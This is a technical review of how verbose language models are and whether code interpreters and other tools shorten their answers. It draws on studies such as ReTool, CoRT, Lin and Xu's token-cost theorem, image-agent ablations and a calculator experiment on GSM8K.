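On code, the longest average answer is 3.2 times the length of the shortest, which is about as large as the gap Nous Research found between open-weights and proprietary models on trivia. The ranking also changes between tasks. R1-Qwen-7B wrote the most text on code generation but was in the middle on tables, where Qwen3-8B wrote only 139 tokens. A model may therefore be wordy on one kind of task and not another.

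Model size doesn't explain much either. The smaller model wrote more code-generation text than the larger one for R1-Llama, but less for Qwen3. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusted for how much work each question required and also found large differences in verbosity that were only weakly related to model size.

Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest responses in *RFEval*, although Nous Research found that it and the larger Magistral model used the most tokens. The two studies used different questions and settings. In *RFEval*, Han and colleagues applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens and could easily shorten the output of a model that tends to repeat itself. They exempted the Qwen family because the penalty lowered the quality of its output. The three models with the longest average responses on code are all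 built on Qwen, so the exemption may explain some of their length if it also covered the R1 versions.

### Why some model families write more

Training is probably the most important cause. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares the verbosity of Mistral's small open-weights models with that of Qwen3 on difficult science questions. Qwen3's training includes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens the successful ones. A more general stage of reinforcement learning follows. The Ministral 3 Instruct models, meant for ordinary chat, skip the reasoning stage, and Liu and colleagues say this likely explains the difference in length.

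They did not test that explanation by adding the stage to their own models, but they did try including more examples of long reasoning in the Instruct models' training data. Scores in science and mathematics improved, but the models also began to second-guess themselves and backtrack too much for a general-purpose chat model. It would be hard to tell from length alone whether a given model had learned to give better answers or to write more superfluous text.

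Training can also make a model's answers longer without making them more useful. After ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, the smallest Ministral 3 reasoning model, with 3 billion parameters, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to match the token probabilities of a larger one, Magistral Small 1.2. For the reasoning models in general, however, they raised the response-length limit during reinforcement learning from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because many responses were being cut off. The models then did better on the hardest problems.

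This may explain why some models in TopBench are wordy. Qwen3-Instruct may write long answers partly because its training rewarded long reasoning on other problems, and it may continue to do so whether or not a question needs it.

Nous Research suggests that makers of proprietary models have cut token use to reduce running costs, while makers of open-weights models have put benchmark scores first. In its data, newer proprietary models tended to use fewer tokens than their predecessors, and newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. But a company that charges by the token also earns more from a long answer, so it has a reason to be brief mainly if customers compare the cost of whole tasks or pay a flat fee.

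The trend among open-weights models has been less consistent in 2026. Artificial Analysis reported in February that GLM-5 used fewer output tokens than GLM-4.7, and in April that Kimi K2.6 used significantly more than K2.5. In July, it reported that Kimi K3 used 21% fewer than K2.6. The price per million output tokens rose from $4 for K2.6 to $15 for K3, which fits the idea that higher prices create more pressure for brevity, but this is only one case. Even with fewer tokens, the output for the same work would cost about three times as much.

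Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can explain only a little of the difference. The open-weights models in Nous Research's study averaged between 3 and 3.4 characters per token, so their token counts for the same text would differ by at most about 13%. Nobody outside the companies can do the same check on hidden reasoning, but a tokenizer would have to be very unusual to produce a twofold gap.

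### Whether tools narrow the gap

Neither Nous Research nor Han and colleagues ran their questions both with and without a tool, and Artificial Analysis' token totals do not separate the two conditions. Of the comparisons discussed here, only TopBench's chart shows how much Python shortens each group's answers. With Python, the two wordy models end up closer to GPT-5.2 in length.

Some of that convergence would occur even if Python shortened every model's answers by the same percentage. Suppose one model writes 2,000 tokens without a tool and another writes 1,000, and Python halves both. The gap between them shrinks from 1,000 tokens to 500, and the first model saves more tokens only because it started with more. To show that tools shorten wordy models' answers proportionally more, a study would have to report each model's percentage reduction, at fixed effort settings and with hidden reasoning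 included.

Artificial Analysis' totals give some reason to doubt that tools generally make open-weights and proprietary models more similar in how much they write. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes tasks in which the model works as an agent and produces files, so the totals reflect a good deal of tool use, yet GLM-5.3 still wrote 2.5 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. However, agents on long tasks may use extra tokens for many things besides calculation, and the gap might have been larger without tools.

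## Moving calculation into code: the token-cost argument and the training results

The offloading reading rests on the idea that a calculation takes fewer tokens in code than in words. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) turned this idea into a theorem about which calculations fit into a given number of tokens. The theorem doesn't imply that a model with a code interpreter will write less, and training experiments from the same year suggest that models have to learn to write shorter answers.

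### The cost of a loop

A loop that checks every whole number from 1 to N takes a few dozen tokens whether N is ten or ten million, while the tokens needed to write out the same checks in words grow in proportion to N. Lin and Xu make the same comparison for three other calculations.

| Calculation | Tokens in code | Tokens in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking N cases | Constant | At least proportional to N |
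| Solving n linear equations in n unknowns | Constant | At least proportional to n², or n³ with every step |
| Finding the Nth Fibonacci number | Constant | At least proportional to N |
| Searching a network with V points and E links | Constant | At least proportional to V + E |

The model then has a budget of B tokens. The token count for an attempt includes everything in the model's context by the end: the prompt, the text and code the model writes, and the results the tool returns. Each token counts once, so the count is lower than the total number of tokens processed when the model rereads its context at every turn.

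Two attempts belong to the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm, even if one is in code and the other in words. A strategy is feasible under budget B if the model has some chance of producing a version of it that costs at most B tokens. According to the theorem, every strategy that is feasible for a text-only model is also feasible for the same model with a tool, and for large enough problems the tool makes further strategies feasible. The proof has two steps:

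1. A model with a tool can ignore it. Any strategy that fits into B tokens without the tool therefore also fits with it.
2. Take an algorithm whose cost in words grows with the size of the problem, and choose a problem so large that this cost exceeds B. The program costs the same few tokens as before, so the strategy is feasible with the tool and not without it.

In the second step, the problem size has to be chosen after the budget. Lin and Xu's wording of the theorem puts the size first, which implies that a single size is too large for every budget. That is false, because any particular calculation can be written out in words if the budget is big enough. In the proof they choose the size after the budget and call it n_B, so they probably meant that order in the theorem too.

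### Averaging 1,000 numbers

Suppose a model has to average 1,000 numbers and needs about 10 tokens to write each running sum, or about 10,000 tokens in total. That would fit within the 16,384-token response limit in Lin and Xu's experiments, but the sums for 2,000 numbers would not. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, even 1,000 numbers would be too many. In Python, `sum(x) / len(x)` is enough for any of these lists.

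How many tokens the code saves depends on where the numbers are. The token counts below use assumed lengths of 4 tokens for each number including its comma, 30 for the program including a line to load the data, and 10 for the result. They leave out the wording of the question and the final sentence.

| Method | Prompt | Model writes | Tool returns | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, numbers in the prompt | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
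| Code, numbers in a file | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Code, numbers copied from the prompt | 4,000 | 4,030 | 10 | 8,040 |

When the program reads the numbers from a file, response length falls by 99.7%. If the model has to copy the numbers into the program, it falls by only 60%, and each extra number adds tokens. One line of code can solve 1,000 equations only if a file or a formula supplies the million coefficients, and printing the solution puts 1,000 numbers into the context. The token count therefore stays constant only if the model doesn't have to type the data and the result is short. TopBench's tool mode met the first condition because the tables were in files.

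Real programs can also be much longer than one line. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports token counts for a system that uses Qwen3 32B to handle alarms. The system generated 14,998 tokens per alarm when it wrote new code each time, and just over half of them were code. When it called ready-made tools instead, it generated 6,225, which is 58% fewer. The sub-agent that had written most of the code also produced half as much reasoning, because calling a tool takes less thought than writing one.

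### A short answer by another route

The theorem compares two ways of carrying out one strategy, but a text-only model might reach the same answer with a different strategy. One of Lin and Xu's own examples illustrates this. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, does such a polygon exist?

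Their model first reduced the geometry to an equation,

m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π,

where x lies between 0 and 1 and isn't ½. It then wrote a program of fewer than 30 lines that goes through all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program subtracts π from the left-hand side and checks whether the difference changes sign between 0 and ½ or between ½ and 1. The program printed 940, which is correct. Doing this in words could take 40,000 evaluations. At 20 tokens each, that would be 800,000 tokens, far beyond the model's limit.

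But the signs follow a pattern that a person can find without a computer. At x = 0 the difference is negative if n is less than 6 and positive if n is more than 6. At x = 1 the same is true of m. At x = ½ the difference is negative if m + n is at most 12 and positive otherwise. A sign change therefore occurs in two situations:

- m + n is at least 13 and one of the numbers is 5 or less, which covers 910 pairs.
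- m + n is at most 12 and one of the numbers is 7 or more, which covers 30 pairs.

The total is again 940, and the argument takes a few hundred tokens. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because sorting the pairs into cases is a different algorithm from checking them all. But it means a text-only answer can be short even when the obvious program would be impossible to carry out in words. Part of the interpreter's benefit here was that it made a further insight unnecessary.

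Feasibility is also a weak condition, because it requires only a nonzero chance of producing the right text. A separate theorem by Lin and Xu sets a minimum probability. They imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a random function that only the tool can compute. A text-only model has to guess the output, and a guess at an m-bit output is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The proof assumes that the text-only model can't do the calculation at all. But a model could in principle write out the steps of a real hash function, which scrambles data by fixed rules, so in practice the obstacle is again the number of tokens and the risk of a mistake.

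### Accuracy over many attempts

Lin and Xu tested their ideas on contest mathematics with Qwen3-8B. They trained the model to solve problems with a Python interpreter, using reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems. Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems in a larger set that a program can grade reliably.

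| Benchmark | k = 1, text-only | k = 1, Python | k = 256, text-only | k = 256, Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The advantage at k = 256 is useful evidence because a model that only makes careless mistakes should get a problem right at least once in 256 attempts. The AIME sets are too small to show much, since each has 30 problems and the gaps are two and three problems. The Omni-MATH-512 result is more convincing. Of its 512 problems, the model with Python solved about 79 (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, while the text-only model solved about 9 (1.8%) that the model with Python never solved.

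Some of the gap may come from training rather than Python. Lin and Xu label the Python model in this comparison as trained with reinforcement learning and the text-only model simply as Qwen3-8B. They also trained a text-only version, but the label suggests they used the original model here. The difference in training probably matters most at k = 1. Earlier work they cite found that reinforcement learning on text makes models more reliable on a single attempt, but that the same models without that training often do better when both get many attempts.

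Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helps only on problems that need a lot of calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each problem and the idea behind its solution, then rate the problem's "algorithmic friendliness". A 5 means that a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly, and a 1 means that the problem is abstract and computation can't solve it. Python's advantage was largest on problems rated 4 or above, but the model with Python still led by about 9 percentage points at k = 256 on problems rated 2.5 or below.

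These ratings are one model's judgment, and a problem with an abstract official solution may have a numerical shortcut. Still, the result fits how Lin and Xu saw the model use code. In one problem, it had to find the largest value of λ for which a condition on two cubic equations always holds. It guessed √3 from a simple case, used Python to find the roots for several other choices of coefficients, and then went back to algebra to prove the guess. Without Python, it would probably have tried fewer cases, so the code didn't replace arithmetic that the model would otherwise have written out. Using an interpreter this way can raise accuracy without shortening the answer, and pass@k doesn't measure length.

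Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, varied the amount of calculation directly. Their models had to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step, a model got the g terms found so far and a set of examples, and had to cancel the effect of the known terms on every example before it could identify the next term. The prompt contained everything the model needed, but the work per example grew with g. Without tools, accuracy collapsed as g increased, earlier for small models than for frontier ones. It didn't collapse when the models could write and run code. This supports the view that long calculations in text go wrong because of their length, even when each step is within the model's ability.

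### ReTool: learning to use the interpreter

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported the often-quoted figure that code shortens answers by 40% in *ReTool*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in two stages. First, the model imitated worked solutions in which code and its output replaced manual calculations. Then it practiced on problems with a live interpreter through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. There was no reward for brevity or for code that ran without errors.

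| Version of the model | Interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | No | 26.7% | Not reported |
| After imitation | Yes | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | Yes | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Trained the same way on text only | No | 40.0% | 36.7% |

During the second stage, average response length on the two AIME sets fell from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The model had the interpreter both before and after this stage, so the 40% fall measures the effect of learning to use it rather than the effect of access. A comparison with the text-only model in the last row would better show the effect of access, but Feng and colleagues report that model's accuracy and not its response length.

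Answer length dropped sharply at first and then rose gently. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to code replacing long written calculations, and the later rise to more varied and complex code. The number of lines of code grew almost fivefold over the whole stage. By the end, nearly 98% of answers contained code, and the code appeared earlier in the answer.

If the code got longer while the whole answer got 4,000 tokens shorter, the prose must have shrunk by more than 4,000. For example, if code grew from 200 tokens to 1,000, prose fell from 9,800 to 5,000. We would expect this if the model moved calculation into code, though some of the lost prose may have been hesitation or repetition instead. Feng and colleagues don't report how much of it was each.

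Rising accuracy could also explain part of the fall, because wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, averaged over the two AIME sets. If wrong answers were 6,000 tokens longer than right ones throughout, having fewer of them would reduce the average by about 1,200 tokens, less than a third of the observed fall. The training setup may also have contributed, because it limited sequences to 16,384 tokens. A response cut off before giving its answer presumably earns −1, so the training discouraged very long answers even though the reward did not depend on length.

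One of the paper's problems shows how writing code can prevent mistakes. It asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through the remainders in text, corrected itself several times and settled on 5624. After training, it wrote a program that tries the digits from 9 downward and found the correct answer, 5694.

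The text answer, 5624, does have the required property, since 1624, 5124, 5614 and 5621 are all multiples of 7. The model's search was incomplete because it missed that the third digit could also be 9, which leaves the same remainder as 2 when divided by 7. A loop over all the digits checks such alternatives without the model having to remember them.

### CoRT: late code and distrusted results

*ReTool* doesn't explain why a model with an interpreter would write 10,000 tokens. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two behaviors that could explain it. When asked to solve problems with Python, DeepSeek-R1 often did a complicated calculation in words first and used code only to check the result. When it used code first, it often redid the calculation in words instead of relying on the output.

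Either habit can make an answer longer than it would have been without the interpreter. If a calculation takes w tokens in words and c tokens in code, a model that uses only code needs c tokens. A model that does the calculation both ways uses w + c tokens, compared with w if it had no interpreter.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of teaching models to use code, in a training method they call CoRT. In the first, they inserted a general hint at the start of the model's reasoning about solving the problem with several Python calls. This raised the share of problems on which the model used code from 50% to 90%, but it still did tedious calculations itself and rechecked Python's output. In the second, they went through 30 solutions by hand and put hints where the model was about to waste tokens. They added a remark that Python could do the work when the model began a tedious calculation,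 and a remark that there was no need to doubt Python's output when it began to recheck it. On one AIME problem, which involved calculating two volumes, these hints saved about 5,000 tokens.

They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on examples of each kind. For the placed hints, they trained the model again on its own solutions to 820 problems, leaving out solutions that were wrong or showed either habit. The table gives results on AIME 2024.

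| Model | Interpreter | Accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | No | 72.9% | Baseline |
| Placed hints, 30 examples | Yes | 72.1% | About 30% below the starting model |
| General hint | Yes | 77.3% | Probably 12,000 to 14,000 |
| Placed hints, further training | Yes | 76.7% | About 7,000, or 40–50% below the general hint |
| QwQ-32B, for comparison | No | 79.5% | About 14,000 |

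The range for the general hint follows from the reported 7,000 tokens and the 40–50% saving. It suggests that a model can use an interpreter on most problems and still write about as much as a strong text-only model such as QwQ-32B. Li and colleagues also found that the general hint had no significant advantage over plain text reasoning when the token budget was tight.

The two models also used code for different purposes. With the general hint, 68% of the code checked results the model had already reached in words (the paper gives 82% elsewhere). With placed hints, 49% did, and the rest calculated something new.

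These savings only partly support the offloading interpretation. Some of the text that disappeared was manual rechecking of arithmetic that Python had already done correctly, and accuracy hardly changed without it. Those rechecks were padding, although a model reasoning without a tool may well need to recheck its arithmetic.

The 30% reduction also can't be attributed to the interpreter alone, because the training examples taught the model to be concise. Training on equally well-edited text solutions might also have shortened its answers, but Li and colleagues didn't train a model that way for comparison. Correct and incorrect answers both became shorter, which would fit either explanation.

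When Lin and Xu rewarded only correct answers in training, their model with a Python interpreter wrote about 4,000 tokens on AIME 2025 problems before its first line of code. After they adjusted the training to favor early code, the first call came at about 1,000 tokens, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy did not change significantly, so on these problems at least, the timing of the code seems to have been largely a matter of style.

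### Shorter turns and longer totals

Contest mathematics suits code well, so Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 107 varied reasoning and planning tasks and tested them on 37 others. Without extra training, access to an interpreter barely changed the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the test tasks, from 44.1% to 44.4%, and lowered its score on the training tasks from 40.8% to 35.9%. The model scored 60.1% on the test tasks after imitating worked examples and 72.4% after reinforcement learning.

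Answers often get longer when models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues saw no significant increase and suggest three possible reasons. Code may reduce the need for a long search in words, which would be offloading. The other two reasons don't involve offloading: the imitation stage may already have taught the model to reason at length, or the reasoning may be spread over several turns.

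However, the chart by Chen and colleagues shows the average length per turn, not per answer. They describe their model as using more tokens and time than single-turn text reasoning. The reward included a small penalty for taking more than six turns, and most problems needed fewer than four runs of code, so token and time use stayed moderate.

*ReVision* (2026) reports reasoning length both per turn and per question for an agent that answers questions about images. With tools, its reasoning per turn shrank by 60.5% to 89.8% on all six benchmarks, counting only turns that contained reasoning. Total reasoning per question fell by 31.3% to 65.2% on five of them. On the sixth, WikiVQABench, reasoning per turn fell by 72.1% but the total rose by 8.6%, so the agent must have taken about 3.9 times as many reasoning turns (1.086 ÷ 0.279). The per-turn figure alone would have hidden the increase in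 total reasoning. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) describes other image agents whose output did not reliably shrink with tools.

### Training a model to check its work

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that training in self-checking made wrong answers shorter, not longer as one might expect if distrust of results wastes tokens. They used the *ReTool* training method and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the worked examples to include four habits: checking intermediate results, backtracking from failed attempts, breaking a problem into subgoals, and working backward from the goal.

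The length comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on AIME 2024. The model trained on the rewritten examples gave shorter wrong answers than the model with standard training, both after imitation and after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it was more accurate at eight of ten checkpoints and its answers were consistently shorter. The standard model's answers tended to get longer as training went on, with little gain in accuracy.

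A possible explanation is that a well-placed check exposes a dead end early, so the model stops building on a mistake. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues didn't test this directly. The explanation would be compatible with CoRT, because testing whether an intermediate result satisfies the problem can reveal a wrong approach, which redoing Python's arithmetic by hand can't do. Both models had an interpreter, so the comparison is again evidence about how a model uses code, not about the effect of having access to it.

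The benefit depended on the model. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier MATH500 problem set after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Standard training | With the four habits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-8B already reasoned at length before this training. Imitating the standard examples made its answers much shorter, and its accuracy fell from 37.9% to 27.3% on AIME 2025 but rose from 73.7% to 88.2% on MATH500. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the abrupt change in length contributed to the drop on AIME. If so, some of the lost text had helped the model solve hard problems, even though it didn't need that text for easier ones.

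They also made models write more instead of less. Each time a model was about to finish reasoning and write its code, they replaced the end marker with a word such as "wait", "let" or "check" to force it to continue. This extra reasoning helped some models and harmed others, even though all of them could leave the calculation to Python. Adding "let" twice improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on all six kinds of task tested, and raised its mathematics score from 18.6% to 24.6%. The same change made Qwen3-4B worse on five of the six, and its mathematics score fell from 32.9% to 30.0%. For Qwen3-8B, "let" raised the score on optimization problems from 20.0% to 23.2%, while "wait" didn't improve any of the six.

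## Tool access that saved no tokens or lowered accuracy

Models wrote less in *ReTool* and CoRT after training taught them to use code well, but two experiments from 2026 suggest that access to a tool doesn't by itself make a model's answers shorter or better. In one, image-reasoning agents wrote slightly more with their tools than without them, and solved mostly the same problems. In the other, three models did much worse at school arithmetic when they had a calculator.

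### Two image agents with and without their tools

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two small open agents that answer questions about images and can run code, for example to crop and enlarge part of a picture. They tested each agent on 15 benchmarks, with and without its tools. For comparison, they trained a text-only model of similar size on data from the same source, with all tool calls removed from the worked examples.

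The table gives the average number of tokens per answer, including reasoning and tool calls but excluding what the tools return. Nine of the benchmarks mostly test perception, such as reading text or charts, and six test mathematics and logic.

| Agent and benchmarks | With tools | Tools disabled | Text-only model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyesV2, all 15 | 445 | 413 | 275 |
| DeepEyesV2, perception | 340 | 122 | 197 |
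| DeepEyesV2, mathematics and logic | 602 | 849 | 391 |
| Thyme, all 15 | 272 | 259 | 275 |
| Thyme, perception | 185 | 160 | 197 |
| Thyme, mathematics and logic | 401 | 407 | 391 |

DeepEyesV2's average answer length overall rose by only 8% with tools, but that average combines two large and opposite effects. On perception tasks, its answers became almost three times as long. On V* Bench, a test of fine visual detail, they went from 56 tokens to 354. A question about the color of a small object takes a few words to answer, so there is no long calculation for code to replace, and almost all of the code is added length.

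On mathematics and logic, tools shortened DeepEyesV2's answers by 29%. Its accuracy hardly changed, since having tools corrected 11.4% of its answers and spoiled 11.6%. The shorter answers may not reflect offloading, because the text-only model wrote even less (391 tokens) and had a slightly higher average score on the same six benchmarks (51.3 against 49.4). DeepEyesV2 wrote 849 tokens without tools, but a model of this size evidently didn't need that many to do as well.

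DeepEyesV2 may have written so much without tools because its training had taught it to rely on them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an artificial restriction can distort a comparison. The paper tests two image models on six benchmarks with a crop-and-zoom tool, with no tool, and with a description of the tool but no permission to use it.

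| Model | No tool | Description only | Working tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

Qwen3-VL, whose original training included using the tool, scored 8.2 percentage points higher with it than without it. The gain would seem to be 21.2 points if the baseline were the condition in which the model was given only the tool's description. Qwen2.5-VL had no such training and scored lower with the tool than without it. Nearly all of that loss also appeared when the model was given only the description, so the tool's output probably did not cause it.

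Thyme's figures are much weaker evidence about tools because it rarely used them. It called a tool on only 804 of about 28,000 questions, while DeepEyesV2 did so on nearly all of them. On V* Bench, Thyme used tools for 31 of 191 questions, yet its average answer grew by 74 tokens. If its other answers stayed the same length, the 31 answers that used tools must have grown by about 460 tokens on average. Thyme's tool calls may therefore have added many tokens even though its overall average barely changed.

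### Problems solved either way

The agents solved few problems with tools that were not also solved without them. DeepEyesV2 solved roughly 17,300 problems with tools. For 93.2% of these, the same agent with its tools disabled or the text-only model also found the answer, which leaves about 1,200 that were solved only with tools. For Thyme, the share also solved without tools was 96.0%.

These percentages make the tools look slightly more dispensable than they were, because two different models each attempted the problems without tools. DeepEyesV2 alone, with its tools disabled, solved about 85% of the problems it had solved with them. Some of the remaining 15% may be due to chance, since a model that answers the same questions twice will get some of them right only once. Across all 15 benchmarks, tools corrected 9.3% of DeepEyesV2's answers and spoiled 9.4%, about what would be expected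 if tools made no difference and the answers varied from run to run.

Tools may have helped more on difficult problems. Of the MathVision problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 25.7% went unsolved without them, compared with 0.7% on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. But luck probably also plays a larger role on hard problems, where a model's answers are less certain.

Guo and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, judge what each tool call contributed by comparing the agent's reasoning before the call with the result. They checked 40% of these judgments by hand. On text-reading tasks, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls only confirmed its earlier reasoning. In some such calls, an agent just displays the original image again. On real-world images, 63.7% of the calls failed or contributed nothing.

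According to the judge, 40.4% of the calls on mathematics and logic gave the agent new, correct information that it then used. Even these calls were often unnecessary. Of the problems across all the benchmarks on which DeepEyesV2 made such a call, it could solve 59.7% with its tools disabled.

Much of the extra text in tool mode is therefore a new kind of padding, code written to get an answer the model could have given without it. Models also write such code for text-only problems. DeepSeek-R1 did this in the CoRT study, and Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same behavior in most of the models they tested. They also found that answers that took more computation tended to be less correct. Hard problems could explain this, because they lead to more tool calls and more mistakes.

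### Keeping only the call or only its result

If tools help because of what they compute, removing their results should lower scores more than removing the calls. Guo and colleagues tested this by editing answers in which the agents had already used a tool. They deleted only the tool's result in one version and only the agent's call in the other. The table gives DeepEyesV2's scores.

| What the agent could see | Mathematics and logic, average | ChartQA |
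| --- | --- | --- |
| Call and result | 49.4 | 88.1 |
| Call only | 47.9 | 87.1 |
| Result only | 43.3 | 80.2 |

DeepEyesV2 scored 1.5 points lower on mathematics and logic without the result of the tool call, and about 6 points lower without the call itself. On V* Bench, it scored slightly higher without the result (83.8) than with it (82.2).

One explanation is that code is also a form of written reasoning. A program that subtracts one bar's height from another's and divides by the total sets out the method even if nobody runs it, and the model can often do the arithmetic itself. A bare result such as 0.34 doesn't show what the number means. Alternatively, DeepEyesV2 may have performed poorly because its training never included a result without a call. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the result wasn't the most important part of the exchange.

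Thyme's scores barely moved in either version, as one would expect from an agent that so rarely called a tool.

These findings may apply only to small agents and to questions about images. *AgentVista* (2026) tested larger models on much harder visual tasks and found clear gains from tools. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 18.2% without tools to 27.3% with a full set. It reached only 20.1% with image tools alone but 26.3% with search alone, so most of the benefit came from information that wasn't in the picture. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy instead rose from 13.4% to 17.2% with image tools and didn't improve with search alone.

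### A calculator for school arithmetic

The second experiment used text and a much simpler tool, a calculator. Researchers gave it to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, along with 500 school arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K collection. In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total, which is 72.

Each problem came in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences, for a total of 2,500 questions. The distracting sentences gave background about selling clips, restated the facts in other words, described another person's sales, or added vague rumors.

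With plain chain-of-thought reasoning, the three models got 85.4%, 91.4% and 90.7% right. With the calculator, they got 52.1%, 75.8% and 76.6%. The distracting sentences were not the main cause of this drop, since accuracy also fell sharply on the original problems alone, from 91.0% to 51.2% for Qwen3-4B, from 94.0% to 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, and from 93.2% to 75.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

To find out where the accuracy went, the researchers changed one part of the setup at a time:

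1. In plain reasoning, the model works through the problem in words.
2. In the next condition, it still has no tool but must answer in the style used for tool calls.
3. It then gets a calculator that returns nothing useful.
4. Finally, it gets a calculator that works.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reasoning | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
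| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Working calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

For Qwen3-4B, the format cost 0.60 points, having to go through a useless calculator cost another 54.20, and making the calculator work recovered 21.44. The total effect is

−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points,

which takes the model from 85.44% to 52.08%. The same sum gives −15.64 points for Qwen3-32B and −14.12 for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers call the losses from the format and the calling procedure a "tool-use tax".

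The procedure of calling tools probably caused only part of the 54.20-point loss. The prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and to do none in its head. A model that obeys is stuck when the calculator returns nothing, whereas in ordinary use it would get its number. The sizes of the loss from the calling procedure and the gain from a working calculator therefore depend on how unhelpful the useless calculator was, but the overall fall of 33.36 points does not.

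Part of the fall may have a more ordinary cause, which is that the two prompts asked for the answer at different points. The plain-reasoning prompt asked for a step-by-step calculation first and the answer last. In tool mode, the final response had to list the evidence, give the answer, and then briefly explain it. A model that followed this order had little room to reason in writing before answering, so the experiment may have measured the effect of less written reasoning along with the effect of a calculator.

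### The cost of a required format

Qwen3-32B lost 12.84 points from the tool-style format alone, without access to any tool. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found similar losses when models were asked to answer in machine-readable formats such as JSON. Asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.8 points. All six open-weights models tested did worse on average with a required format, while three of the four proprietary models, all recent, lost little or nothing.

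In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, one in free text and one in a required format, the formatted answer was shorter 71% of the time. The median difference over all pairs was 162 tokens. About a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong in the required format. This share was lowest when the two answers were about the same length, and it rose above 40% when the formatted answer was far shorter or far longer.

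A second experiment gives better evidence that suppressing the reasoning causes the errors. Most of the accuracy loss disappeared when Lee and colleagues let the models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format. The text that the format had removed must often have been useful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it was padding. They warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format is part of the task, but Qwen3-32B's 12.84-point loss occurred in a condition with no function to call.

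It is less clear why a format hurts some models more than others. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that it hurts models that are near the limit of their ability. In its tests, a Claude Haiku model scored 80.7% when told to answer in prose and 52.5% when given equivalent instructions for JSON, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way. In the calculator experiment, however, the format hurt Qwen3-32B far more than the weaker Qwen3-4B.

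### Stopping too soon

The calculator experiment measured tool calls rather than tokens, so we can't tell whether the answers got shorter. But the errors suggest that the models did too little work. The most common error was stopping before the calculation was complete, which accounted for 58% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers in tool mode, 70% of Qwen3-32B's and 51% of GPT-4.1-mini's. In Natalia's problem, for example, a model might calculate 48 ÷ 2 and report 24 as the total.

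The models averaged between 1.05 and 1.45 tool calls per question. One call can be enough, since a model can enter 48 + 48 ÷ 2 as a single expression, but it then has to plan the whole calculation before the call. When it reasons in writing, it can plan as it goes.

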